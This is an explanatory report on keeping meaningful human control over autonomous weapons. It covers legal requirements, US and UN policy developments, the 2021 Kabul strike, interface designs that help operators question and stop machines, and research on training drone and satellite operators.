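People who want a competent person watching at the moment of attack argue that no one else can know who is there. An engineer who trained the software two years ago can't know that a family has just walked into the yard. The law of war seems to assume that someone can notice such changes. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive.

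Others also object on moral grounds to machines selecting people as targets, even if the software never makes a mistake. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) reports that an expert from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) said weapons that do this reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

Trabucco thinks the debate pays too much attention to the operator. She divides a weapon's life into design, operational planning and the engagement itself, and finds human judgement in all three. Designers set limits on what the software may do and choose how it presents information. An operator who is told that a target is 95% likely to be an enemy may react differently from one who is told there is a one-in-twenty chance that it isn't. Planners decide whether to use the weapon in a city or over empty sea, which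 may affect the risk to civilians more than anything an operator does later.

Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* develops the same division and goes further on the operator's role. It describes operators as the final safeguard, able to guide, observe and terminate, but says that in some ways they have the least control of anyone involved. Commanders need to understand the risks of a particular system well enough to set limits on its use, but they don't need to write code, just as they don't need to know the physics of bullets.

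In *Meaningful Human Command* (2023), S. Kate Devitt proposed a way to make these earlier decisions explicit. She borrowed the idea from medicine, where patients can write advance care directives for a time when they can't make decisions themselves. In an "advance control directive", people would decide beforehand what an autonomous weapon may do in given circumstances and take responsibility for it. Devitt intended the directives for actions too fast for a person to follow and waits too long for anyone to stay attentive.

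Writing a directive in advance would give people time to think and leave a record of who decided what. The comparison with medical directives has two weaknesses. Patients write directives about their own bodies, whereas a commander would be writing one about people who had no say. A doctor can also interpret a patient's directive when something unexpected happens, but a drone whose link to its operator is jammed can only follow its software.

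An invented example shows why earlier decisions deserve so much attention. Suppose the software would propose 100 wrong targets during a campaign. Limits on where and when the army uses it prevent 80 of them, and operators reject half of the remaining 20, so ten get through. Without the limits, the same operators would let 50 through. The limits prevent more mistakes in this example, but removing the operators would still double the number that get through, to 20.

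Spreading judgement over several stages makes it easier for each person to assume that someone else has exercised it. The designer may understand the software but never see the target area. The commander may know the area but take the software's error rate on trust, while the operator only watches what they have set up. All three contribute, but perhaps none has both the understanding and the responsibility that Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require. Trabucco herself doesn't claim that the stages add up to meaningful human control. Just Security recommends that governments specify where, when and by whom judgement is exercised. This would help if governments also checked that each named person was competent to exercise it.

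NATO's *Human Systems Integration for Meaningful Human Control Over AI-Based Systems* similarly treats control as something that many people have to maintain. A research group on human factors produced the study, which came out on 14 January 2026, according to GovConExec's *NATO Report Examines Meaningful Human Control in Military AI Systems*. It identifies 17 possible methods for securing control, from design guidelines and measures of situation awareness to training for whole organisations. Its "bowtie" model relates methods for the individual operator and the machine to those for organisations and society.

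Nordic Defence Sector reported that the group found no universal solution and hoped its methods would lead to further research. The study is therefore more useful as a list of methods to try than as evidence that any of them works. An army could adopt several methods and still have operators who approve whatever the software proposes.

### When the human crew is wrong

Supporters of autonomous weapons can point out that people who decide at the moment of attack also make terrible mistakes. On 29 August 2021, during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, the American military fired a missile from a Reaper drone at a Toyota in Kabul and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. It thought the driver, Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for an American aid organisation, was preparing a bomb attack.

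The strike team had followed the car for about eight hours. Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, who investigated the strike, blamed mistakes in carrying it out, combined with confirmation bias and poor communication. Confirmation bias is the tendency to interpret new evidence as support for existing beliefs. The video showed a child at the scene about two minutes before the launch, although Said thought the child was easy to miss. He found no violation of the law of war, and recommended assigning someone on future strike teams to challenge the team's assumptions.

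The team had live video, the power to hold fire and far more time than a Patriot operator, so these are clearly not enough to prevent such a mistake. Eight hours of watching may even have made it worse, if each ordinary errand seemed to confirm the team's suspicion. But the strike doesn't show that a machine would have done better, because even software that recognised cars and containers perfectly would still have had to determine what Ahmadi was doing with them.

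Suppose better evidence showed that a crew hits the wrong target in 4% of strikes and an autonomous weapon in 2%. Over 1,000 strikes, the weapon would make 20 fewer mistakes, which is a powerful reason to use it. Anyone who still prefers the crew has to explain why human judgement justifies 20 more wrongful strikes.

The usual reply is that control is also needed for accountability, which accuracy can't replace. After a wrongful strike, relatives and investigators are entitled to know who decided, what that person knew and why it seemed enough. The people affected by the remaining 20 strikes can't learn this from a low error rate. Said could trace the Kabul mistake to particular assumptions and communication failures, and recommend changes. With an autonomous weapon, someone would similarly have to be able to explain why the software chose the target and why they trusted it to.

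The Kabul strike also shows the limits of this reply. The Pentagon decided not to punish anyone for it, even though people were involved at every stage. Accountability worked better as a way to explain and correct the mistake than as a way to punish those responsible.

An army that accepts the reply could still use the more accurate weapon rather than have a less accurate crew make every decision. It could require a named commander who understands the weapon's errors to answer for them. This would satisfy the tracing condition if the commander actually understood the errors, but not people who object to a machine choosing human targets at all.

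### What American rules require

The main American rules on operators are in Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons. The version of 25 January 2023 was still current in March 2026 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). On 5 June, the White House ordered an update and required annual reviews (CSIS, *Defining Autonomy*). The update was due on 3 September, but the government had not published a new version by late September, according to a Chinese-language Xinhua news agency report (谭, 2026, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*).

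The table compares the 2023 version with the five abilities.

| Ability | What the directive requires | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding the weapon's limits | The armed services must certify operators' training in the system's capabilities, doctrine and procedures. They must periodically review that training so that operators and commanders understand the system's limits in realistic conditions, including enemy action | How often to review the training, and what score an operator needs to pass |
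| Knowing the situation | The interface must be easy for trained operators to understand, show who does what, and give clear feedback on the system's status | How recent the information about the target must be |
| Having time | The weapon must finish an attack within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, or else end it or ask the operator for more input | How long an operator must have to decide |
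| Being free to refuse | People who authorise, direct or operate the weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war | Whether an operator can delay a doubtful target without penalty |
| Being able to stop the attack | The interface must give clear procedures for switching functions on and off | What happens if the command can't reach the weapon |

The directive is strongest on understanding and the interface, and covers time and refusal least. Some of the gaps are reasonable because the policy covers everything from ship defences to small drones, and no single time limit would suit them all. The services could fill the gaps with separate standards for each weapon.

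It is also easier to certify that operators have been trained than to establish that they are competent, as the Patriot shootings showed. Autonomous weapons that need senior approval face a stricter check. Before the armed forces can use one, two under secretaries of defense and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that its interfaces, training and procedures "have been demonstrated" to allow appropriate human judgement. Under that wording, they need evidence as well as a course certificate.

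Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this senior review, although the general training and interface requirements still apply. Software that finds and ranks targets for an operator to approve can therefore avoid the review, even though research on automation bias suggests that the operator's approval may add little. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for urgent military need, which is often when crews have had the least time to learn a new weapon.

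A draft defence bill approved by the Senate Armed Services Committee in June would make "appropriate levels of human judgment" a legal requirement, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A later administration would find the standard harder to drop, but the quoted wording is no more specific about what an operator must be able to do.

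### What the Geneva conference decided

International rules could be more specific, as the expert group's draft was for a time. Under its December 2025 text, governments should train people to understand a weapon's capabilities and limits, provide understandable interfaces, test weapons in realistic simulations and take measures against automation bias.

The group adopted a weaker report in September 2026. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the report still says that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, but it no longer refers to predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. These properties matter to operators, who can't learn the limits of a weapon that behaves unpredictably. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) cites a Washington Post report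 that the United States and Russia also forced the removal of a requirement for people to review targets selected by AI. Panama complained that the report lacked guidance on how to apply human judgement and control.

The group did make progress on defining which weapons it was discussing. According to a United Nations transcript, the group's chair explained before the report's adoption that a weapon still counts as autonomous if people choose only a category of target and the system selects which objects in that category to attack. The American directive draws the same line, since it doesn't treat a particular model of tank as a specific group of targets. On Castellanos-Jankiewicz's account, the drone in Zaporizhzhia would be autonomous by both standards, because its operators had set it to find propane tanks.

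The 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, then met in Geneva. On 21 November, they agreed that the expert group would "elaborate" an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapons in 2027 and 2028. They left open whether it would be legally binding, JURIST reported.

The choice of verb was part of the compromise. The conference's president told AFP that some countries had objected to "negotiate" (*Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact*, The New Indian Express, 2026). *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal shrank overnight from a protocol to an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. A reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared in the last hours. Løvold criticises the outcome, but the agreed wording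 supports his view that it commits countries to little.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Supporters argue that the existing laws of war were not written for automated targeting decisions. Campaigners counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding instrument. Austria had warned in September that different national approaches could undermine the law, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The ICRC also wants binding rules, including a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

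The United States prefers voluntary measures. In September, its delegation praised the report's paragraphs on control and human judgement. It asked for more time to work out how existing law applies, and for countries to share their practices voluntarily. Russia said that existing law already covers these weapons and saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It accepted that human control is important but wanted each state to decide what form that control takes.

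The convention works by consensus, so either country can block a binding protocol in 2028 as well. Russia's position would also make it very hard to say that any state had failed to keep human control. One army could give its reviewers eight minutes for each target, another could give its operators 15 seconds to object, and both could claim to have met the requirement.

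## Interfaces that help an operator understand, question and stop the machine

An operator with eight minutes to check a target can still approve the wrong one if the screen shows little except the software's answer. The interface is the set of screens, alarms and controls an operator uses to monitor and direct a machine. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a survey for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), argues that an interface should let the operator see a weapon's state, predict its behaviour and influence it.

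Puscas drew on published research and interviews with specialists, used many examples from the car industry, and ran no tests. Researchers have tested some of the designs in the table, but others are still mostly proposals.

| Design | What the operator does with it | Failure it addresses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display of actions, reasons and predictions | Compares the machine's plan with the situation | Mode confusion, complacency | More to read |
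| Display of uncertainty | Looks harder when the software is unsure | Automation bias | People may misread it |
| Forced cross-check | Makes a judgement or consults another source before approving | Automation bias | Time |
| Named behaviours | Picks a plan, such as "search this area", and sets its limits | Overload from directing several machines | Less control over details |
| Task shifting | Gives up or takes back tasks as the workload changes | Overload, boredom | Confusion about who is doing what |
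| Stop and override | Halts or changes what the machine is doing | Harm from a machine that is wrong | A mistaken stop can lose a target or an aircraft |

### Showing what the machine is doing

A bad display can mislead a crew even when the system has the right data. According to Puscas, the screens on the USS Vincennes gave its crew the impression that the Iranian airliner was descending towards the ship when it was not. That may help explain why the crew rejected correct information.

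Jessie Chen, an author of the US Army's review of supervisory control, and other researchers proposed a model of better displays in 2014. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2022) describes it as one of the two main approaches to transparency, which means how well an interface helps an operator understand a machine's intentions, performance, plans and reasoning. The model has three levels, which correspond to the three parts of situation awareness:

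1. What the machine is doing now and what it is trying to achieve.
2. Why it is doing it.
3. What it expects to happen next.

Suppose a drone turns off its planned route. At the first level, the screen might read "Flying to the northern search area". The second level adds the reason, "Cloud is blocking the camera on the planned route", and the third adds a forecast, "Arriving in four minutes with 40 minutes of fuel left". An operator who sees only the turn may mistake it for a fault and interfere.

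Even the first level can help an operator with several drones. *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) describes a display that shows the task of each drone in a rescue team. In its example, one drone is waiting to make a delivery, two are searching, one is watching an area and one has found a victim. A map alone would show five symbols, and the operator would have to work out which one needed attention.

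In *Utility of Automation Function Transparency and Usability in Supervisory Control*, Kaber reports an experiment with 48 people who had never supervised a drone. Each used one of three versions of a commercial control screen. The clearest version put an alert beside any reading outside its normal range and highlighted the suggested solution to each alarm. With the least clear version, people had to remember or look up the normal ranges and alarm priorities.

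| Measure | Clearest screen | Standard screen | Poorest screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings noticed | 95.1% | 91.7% | 81.0% |
| Time to notice a warning | 4.1 seconds | 9.8 seconds | 9.7 seconds |
| Time to rank alarms by priority | 7.8 seconds | 11.3 seconds | 17.5 seconds |
| Correct answers about the drone and mission | 95% | 91% | 82% |
| Workload, out of 100 | 37 | 44 | 49 |

The clearest screen also read coordinates and measured distances for its users, so the experiment tested extra automation along with a better display. Some questions, such as how many "delete" options a menu contained, had little to do with situation awareness. None of the measures showed whether people would notice a wrong suggestion.

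Kaber's team also made a checklist of about 300 criteria that a novice can apply to a drone's interface in around two and a half hours. In a dissertation on the same experiment, *Effect of Interface Design on Cognitive Workload in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Zhang found that the checklist scores helped predict workload. An army could use such a checklist to reject a poor interface before testing it on crews, although Kaber warns that some design guidelines contradict each other.

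### Finding a satellite's fault faster

A clear display is especially useful to satellite crews because their contacts with each satellite are short. Dorton, Maryeski and colleagues found in *A Case for User-Centered Design in Satellite Command and Control* (2021) that some older control systems need dozens of windows for basic tasks, and that these windows can hide critical readings. Some systems don't mark abnormal readings.

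The team interviewed operators, showed them sketches and mock-ups, and built a display that works somewhat like a web browser. It keeps the important readings and controls in one window and groups readings by task. A summary shows which part of the satellite has a problem, and the operator follows links from there to the faulty reading.

Operators then handled 72 simulated contacts, half with the old display and half with the new one. They succeeded in all 36 contacts with the new display and 34 with the old one, and both failures involved an unexpected fault. They resolved faults 64% faster with the new display. Their average workload during these faults fell from 32 to 16 out of 100, and their ease-of-use rating rose from 56 to 84. The new display made no clear difference to workload when they only had to check the satellite's health.

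If an operator normally spends eight minutes of a ten-minute contact dealing with a fault, the same saving would cut that to just under three minutes and leave about seven for other commands. The real saving might be smaller, because Dorton and colleagues tested their own design and acknowledge that the scenarios were too simple. They did not test an operator dealing with faults on several satellites at once.

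### When reasons help

Better displays of a machine's readings are fairly easy to justify. It is harder to know whether explaining the machine's advice will help an operator catch mistakes, because a convincing explanation can also make bad advice look right.

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (2017), Wright, Chen and colleagues tested explanations from a program that was sometimes wrong. In the first of two experiments, 60 people guided a simulated convoy of three vehicles through a town. Over three half-hour missions, the program suggested 18 route changes, six of them wrong. Messages from a commander contained the information people needed to spot the mistakes. One group saw only the suggestions. A second group also saw a reason, such as fog on the road, and a third saw the reason and how many hours old the report behind it was.

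Showing people the reasons for suggestions made them less likely to accept bad ones. Adding the age of the report encouraged complacency again and made performance worse. Wright and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity, because people had no clear way to decide whether a four-hour-old report of fog, for example, was still true.

Showing only the date of an image on the screen may not help prevent another strike like the one in Minab. The screen should also show the operator when an image is too old to use and how to get a newer one.

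In the second experiment, people also received information about the alternative route, and the program's reasons had little effect on complacency. Differences between individuals mattered more. Independent evidence about both choices may therefore partly replace an explanation.

People can accept bad advice because they are overwhelmed, as well as because they are complacent. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, used eye movements and responses to look for the cause. People who saw no reasons for the advice were probably complacent, but those who saw the most information were more likely to be overwhelmed by it. A reminder to check might help a complacent operator, but an overwhelmed one needs a simpler screen.

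More information can also slow people down, though it doesn't always. Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016), in *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, found that transparency helped people manage several unmanned vehicles without adding to their workload or response times. They contrasted this with earlier research that had found increases in both. The difference may come from the design of the display as much as the amount of information on it.

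Designers use this model widely, but the evidence for it is thin. An early overview by DST Group, Australia's defence research organisation, counted five experiments that had varied the level of transparency. The U.S. Army's *When it comes to robots, reliability may matter more than reasoning* reports that most research on people working with such software had used programs that never made mistakes. Those experiments can't show whether an explanation helps people catch a mistake.

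Civilian research also gives reason for caution. In a 2020 study of more than 1,500 people, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people more likely to accept a program's recommendation whether or not it was right. Sullivan and Weger reported in 2025 that greater transparency increased trust and understanding among 216 participants, but more trust is an improvement only if the machine is reliable enough to justify it.

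The most useful explanations are probably those an operator can check. The message "This object resembles a missile launcher" only repeats the software's conclusion, so the display could also mark the bar that the software identified as a launch rail. An operator who looks there and sees a ladder has good reason to reject the target.

### Showing how sure the software is

Target recognition software can attach a probability to each target, such as 87%. Puscas asks what an operator should do with this number. The operator can't tell from it whether 87% is enough to attack or what the other 13% might be, and people may react differently if the screen shows "13% uncertain" instead. The number can also be far too high if real targets are rarer in use than they were in testing.

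Designers have tried replacing the percentage with something easier to understand, such as a row of ten dots with eight filled in. *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024) tested this on American soldiers in virtual reality. A figure in camouflage walked towards each soldier, who had to decide whether it was a friend or an enemy while also watching nearby windows for a civilian. A box marked the figure, and in some rounds dots or a bar above the box showed how likely the figure was to be an enemy. This estimate became more accurate as the figure came closer.

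Thirty-six soldiers took part, and the researchers analysed data from 29 after excluding those who were drowsy, felt unwell or did very badly. Neither the dots nor the bar changed the overall number of mistakes much. But for distant figures in clear camouflage, both made soldiers less cautious about calling a figure an enemy, and that caution had been useful. With the box alone, soldiers were wrong about 18% of the time when they called such a figure an enemy and 38% of the time when they called it a friend. With the dots, these rates were 33% and 37%.

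The rate of wrong "enemy" calls nearly doubled, although with 29 soldiers the true size of the change is very uncertain. The soldiers seem to have relied more on the software when they couldn't see the target well, which was also when the software's estimate was least accurate. They decided in 3.3 seconds on average, in a task that awarded points to encourage speed, so people with more time might use the same display better.

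In an earlier experiment by Gardony's group, reported in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality* (2022), forty male soldiers did a similar task with a yellow box round the figure, a soft yellow glow or no marking. Their error rates did not differ, which is unsurprising because the marking didn't indicate whether the figure was an enemy. They let the figure come 2.7 metres closer before deciding with the box than with no marking, a delay of less than a second. The glow, which was meant to be less distracting, raised their frustration from 36 to 45 out of 100, and several soldiers said it hurt their eyes.

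Software can also adjust what it does based on its uncertainty. Puscas describes proposals for systems that request help or report that they can't determine an answer. A targeting program with low confidence in a label could withhold it and request another image, so the operator wouldn't have to interpret a 60% confidence score.

### Making the operator judge first

A forced cross-check makes the operator think before the "approve" button works. In the opinion article *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, Holland Michel (2026) proposes that an interface could require the operator to confirm from other sources that no civilians are near a target. Holland Michel doesn't test the idea.

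Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested similar steps in 2021 with 199 people who used a program's advice to choose ingredients for meals. Some had to make their own choice before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it and some had to ask for it. Overall, people followed bad advice less often with these steps than when the screen just showed the advice with an explanation. But they gave the most effective designs the worst ratings, so an army that chose its interface by what operators liked might pick the wrong one.

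Participants in Holbrook and colleagues' drone-strike experiments answered before the robot did, but usually gave way when it disagreed. Having people answer first is therefore not enough by itself, and an interface should respond to a disagreement in some way besides asking the same person to think again.

### An example of a strike-approval screen

The two screens below are an illustration. They show the same invented building, which the software has labelled a military store.

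| | Single "approve" button | Fuller screen |
|---|---|---|
| First view | Picture with the label "military store, 87%" | The same picture with no label |
| Operator's judgement | None until the final click | Operator enters "military", "civilian" or "can't tell", with a reason |
| Image age | Hidden in a menu | "14 months old: too old for this type of target. Request a new image" |
| Contrary evidence | None on the screen | A new wall and gate since the previous image, and a public listing for a school |
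| Civilian indicators | None on the screen | A play area, and people arriving on weekday mornings |
| Software's answer | Visible from the start | Appears after the operator's judgement |
| Disagreement or an old image | Operator can still click "approve" | "Approve" stays locked until a new image arrives and a second reviewer, who has seen neither answer, has checked the target |

The fuller screen can only show evidence from the sources connected to it. If nobody has connected it to public listings, the space for contrary evidence will be empty, and the operator may conclude that the building is safe to strike. The screen therefore has to distinguish between a search that found nothing and no search at all.

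Suppose the software proposes 100 targets, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong. With the single button, reviewers spend 15 seconds per target and approve 78 of the right targets and 16 of the wrong ones. With the fuller screen, they spend three minutes per target and approve 74 right targets and five wrong ones. The fuller screen reduces wrong approvals by 11, but reviewers also approve four fewer right targets. Total checking time rises from 25 minutes to five hours, which is 25 extra minutes for each wrong approval avoided.

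These numbers are invented, and no published test seems to have compared two such screens using people who review real strikes. The benefit could also shrink with use, because a reviewer who enters "military" 50 times a day may start doing it without looking.

### Which decisions can wait

An army that spends three minutes on every target may lose to one that spends 15 seconds, depending on what happens during those three minutes.

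Cross-checking a building as a target takes up only the reviewers' time, because the building will still be there afterwards, and they can do much of the work before a war starts. There is no time to cross-check an incoming missile, so operators need to take care beforehand, when they decide whether to switch on the automatic defence.

The difficult cases are targets that may leave. Suppose the 80 right targets in the example are mobile missile launchers, each staying in one place for 30 minutes on average and equally likely to leave at any moment. If there are enough reviewers to avoid a queue, about 9% of the launchers leave during the extra two and three-quarter minutes that the fuller screen takes. The army then hits 67 launchers instead of 78 and makes no more than five wrong strikes instead of 16, so about one more launcher survives for each wrong strike avoided.

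An officer could reasonably accept that exchange for launchers parked far from the front and reject it for launchers about to fire on a city. When there is no time for the full check, the officer could use a shorter one, such as looking for civilians in live video. The objection is a good argument against making every check equally long, but it doesn't justify a single button for buildings that have stood in the same place for ten years.

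The interface also needs a rule for what happens if the operator doesn't answer. In the convoy experiment, the vehicles kept to their original route if people didn't acknowledge a suggestion within 15 seconds. For a strike on a building, the equivalent is to hold fire. A ship's missile defence may need to fire if nobody answers, and its crew should know this before they switch it on.

### Choosing a plan by name

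Operators can spend more time on judgement if they don't have to give a machine every instruction separately. With named behaviours, the operator picks a plan such as "search", "follow" or "hold", sets its limits, and leaves the details to the software. For example, the operator might tell a drone to "search this valley until 14:30 and stay above 300 metres". This fits studies of reconnaissance drones, cited by Puscas, in which operators wanted to "fly the camera", pointing it where they needed to look instead of controlling the aircraft's movements.

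The US Space Force has used this approach in a prototype called MACHINA, which directs a worldwide network of telescopes that track satellites and debris. A person chooses an objective, such as keeping track of one satellite, and sets its start, end and priority. The software turns the objective into requests for particular observations and schedules them on the telescopes (Fitzgerald, Morris and colleagues, 2024, *Building Trust in Human-Machine Teaming for Autonomous Space Sensing*).

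Fitzgerald and colleagues interviewed a handful of the system's testers and likely users, one of whom had 40 years' experience. They wanted to know what would make them trust the software, including which tasks people would be willing to hand over. Interviews like these can improve a design while it is still easy to change, but they don't show whether operators make better decisions with the system.

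Operators can misunderstand the name of a drone's behaviour. An operator who chooses "search" may not realise that the drone will leave the area to follow something it finds, or that "search" includes permission to attack. Watchkeeper's "master override" caused this kind of confusion. A safer interface would show the planned route on a map, list what the drone may do without the operator's approval, and use clearly different names for watching and attacking.

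The operator also gives up some flexibility. If no behaviour fits the situation, someone has to direct the machine step by step, and that skill may have faded.

### Shifting tasks as the workload changes

Some designers want the software to take over tasks when the operator is overloaded and hand them back when the workload drops. Puscas describes a US Air Force concept in which tasks can move in either direction, at the operator's request or under rules set in advance, which might apply when the link fails or a person has too little time to decide.

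To do this automatically, the machine has to estimate how busy the operator is. Zhang found that the length of people's blinks varied with the interface and was related to how much they knew about the drone's state. A camera could measure this without interrupting anyone. But tiredness or dry air may also change how people blink. Puscas describes military use of such measurements as largely exploratory.

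Which tasks the software takes over matters more than the method of measurement. Suppose a sensor operator is following a lorry when a fuel warning appears. The software could check the fuel and keep the drone circling, leaving the operator free to watch the lorry. If it took over the judgement about the lorry instead, it would remove the operator from the decision that most needs a person. Puscas cites a proposal to give people the riskiest and most morally important tasks.

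Each transfer of a task between operator and machine can cause mode confusion. Early studies of automated cars found crashes in which drivers thought the car was handling more of the driving than it was. *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming* describes displays that show the machine's estimate of the operator's state and who is responsible for each task. A drone crew could use such a display to correct a wrong estimate or to refuse to take a task back until they were ready.

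Task shifting could also help with boredom, which can be severe even in a short session. Three of the 76 people recruited for the first convoy experiment fell asleep during it. Puscas cites a British defence report that suggests asking operators to search for particular objects or investigate anything unusual. The tasks need to be useful, because an operator who spends a shift dismissing pointless prompts may dismiss an important one too.

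### Stop and override controls

"Override" can mean taking control from the computer or switching off one of its safety checks. An interface should have separate controls for these, because only the second removes a protection. "Stop" is also ambiguous, because an aircraft can't simply switch itself off in the air. Each control needs a label saying what the machine will do next.

This table illustrates one possible arrangement for an armed drone.

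| Control | Who can use it | What the screen confirms | What the drone then does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | Anyone in the crew | The drone has locked its weapons | Keeps flying and watching |
| Break off | Anyone in the crew | The drone has ended the attack and is on a new heading | Flies to a safe holding point |
| Take control | The pilot | Which functions the pilot now controls | Follows the pilot's commands |
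| Resume | The commander | Which target and limits now apply | Continues only with a new approval |

Anyone on its own side can stop this drone, but only the commander can let it resume, because a mistaken stop usually does less harm than a mistaken attack. On a ship's missile defence system, however, a mistaken stop could let a missile through and sink the ship. Both systems also have to check that a stop command comes from their own side, or an enemy could disable them with a false one.

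Confirmation of a stop command has to come from the drone. A button that changes colour when pressed shows only that the control station has registered the press. The screen should distinguish between a command the station has sent, one the drone has received and one the drone has carried out. If no confirmation arrives, the operator should assume that the attack is continuing and try another way to stop it or warn people.

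A stop control works only if the operator uses it early enough. Suppose a drone is diving at 100 kilometres an hour, the operator needs four seconds to notice a problem and press "break off", and the signal and turn take another two. The drone covers about 167 metres in those six seconds, so if a child appears when the drone is 150 metres from the target, the operator cannot stop the attack in time. A countdown to the last moment when a stop command would work would show the operator how much time remained, and show commanders how much of each attack no one could stop.

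In a 2021 summary reproduced by Puscas, the chair of the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons noted that there might always be a point after which no one could intervene. The chair added that a requirement to be able to deactivate a weapon might exceed what states require of the weapons they already use.

Holland Michel argues that control can't just mean having "a kill-switch that you'll never touch". Even a well-designed stop button depends on an operator who recognises when to press it, has pressed it before under realistic conditions, and knows what the drone will do afterwards.

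## Training operators and testing that they stay competent

An operator who may have to stop an attack within seconds needs practice doing so when something is going wrong. Working with reliable automation rarely provides that practice, so armed forces have to arrange it and then check that it worked. Training designers also have to decide whether future supervisors should first learn to do the job by hand.

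### Learning the job by hand first

Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, gave reasons for training operators on a manual system before an automated one. On a manual system, beginners can start with simple situations and work up to harder ones. An automated system may give them little to do until something fails, and it may filter out the information they need to learn to recognise patterns. But the researchers, who were writing after the Patriot shootings, left open whether operators should train this way and called for experiments.

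In *Implications for Automation Assistance in Unmanned Aerial System Operator Training*, Blitch (2012) tested part of this argument on 20 students who had never flown. They practised slowing down, turning and descending in a Predator simulator, with 20 one-minute attempts at each. During the turns, an autopilot handled the throttle and pitch for half the students. Everyone then landed the simulated drone five times without the autopilot.

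The students who had used the autopilot strayed further from the correct descent path, with an average error score of 186 compared with 124 for the others. The groups did not differ significantly in how well they followed the route over the ground. By the fifth landing, the descent error scores were 132 for the autopilot group and 111 for the others, and the difference was no longer significant. None of the students ever met the simulator's landing standard, so the results apply to the first few hours of learning rather than to competent pilots.

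This is some evidence that automation can slow the learning of a manual skill. It doesn't show that manual practice helps someone whose job is to supervise, and research by Cummings's group at Duke suggests that such practice may not help.

*The Impact of Increasing Autonomy on Training Requirements* (Cummings, Huang and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which people searched for targets in a simulated drone mission. At the lowest level of automation, they searched the images themselves. At the highest, software showed them its best guess at a target, which was occasionally wrong. The researchers also compared people who had practised the basic skills with people who had not.

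The training did not change how long people took to search, but novices who had both the basic training and the automated search misclassified more targets. The researchers took this as a sign of automation bias. More experienced operators made significantly fewer mistakes when the software was wrong.

Surprisingly, practice made novices worse, perhaps because it gave them confidence before it gave them much skill, or because searching by hand made them glad to leave the work to the software. The result for experienced operators doesn't prove that experience protects people from bad advice, since they may have differed from the novices in other ways.

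In a separate experiment, people flew a real drone through a mock-up of a damaged nuclear plant, read a control panel and brought the drone back. Duke University's *Experimental Overview* describes a plan to recruit 36 people and divide them into three groups. One group learned and used joystick controls, another learned and used a map on which they placed waypoints, and the third learned both but used the map in the test. After participants read the panel, they heard an explosion, and changes to the building forced them to find a new way out.

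Kim (2018), in *The Impact of Skill-based Training Across Different Levels of Autonomy*, reported that after an explosion, people who had learned only the map did better than those with joysticks. People who had learned both methods did badly, although the researchers had expected them to do best because finer control might help at that point. Kim concluded that extra training can damage existing skills as well as add new ones.

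*The Impact of Different Levels of Autonomy and Training*, by Zhou, Zhu and colleagues including Kim, seems to analyse the same experiment. People tended to complete the task more often with the map than with the joystick, but the difference was not statistically significant. The team also used hidden Markov models to infer people's strategies from their sequences of actions. In these models, people who had learned both methods were worse at choosing the right action at the right time than people who had learned only the map.

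The two sets of habits may have interfered with each other. Someone used to correcting a drone's drift with a joystick may keep adjusting waypoints when it would be better to wait. The people who learned both methods may also have been tired, because their training took longest. The result could also be partly chance, because the 36 people were split into groups of only 12. If nine of 12 people in one group finished a task and six of 12 in another did, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 40% of the time.

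In both Blitch's experiment and the Duke drone study, people did better when their practice closely matched the test. Blitch's students had to land without the autopilot that some of them had practised with, and some of the Duke participants practised with a joystick they never used in the test. An air force should therefore teach hand-landing to crews who may have to do it, but it has less reason to teach joystick flying to crews whose drone has no joystick, like Watchkeeper's. Manual control isn't necessarily faster in an emergency either. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Human-Automation Interaction Considerations for Unmanned Aerial System Integration* (2018), Cummings said that supervisory control can slow people down in a simulated accident, but no more than manual control does.

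Reading images is different, because a reviewer who checks the software's labels still has to judge the image. The 2019 experiment suggests that practising without the software is not enough, so reviewers should also practise with software that is sometimes wrong.

### What a course should contain

Hawley and colleagues describe training scenarios as the curriculum for this kind of job. Trainers list the tasks operators must perform, including mental ones, and then write scenarios that require those tasks. Afterwards, an instructor explains why each decision was good or bad. The table gives example exercises for the main parts of a course.

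| Part of the course | Drone crew | Satellite crew or image analyst |
|---|---|---|
| How the system works and fails | Predict what the landing software will do if two height sensors disagree | Say which gyroscope the computer will use after a fault |
| Wrong advice | Check targets that software has labelled, some of them wrongly | Notice that a low collision probability comes from poor tracking |
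| Takeover | Deal with a bad approach that begins without warning | Recover a satellite from safe mode in ten-minute contacts |
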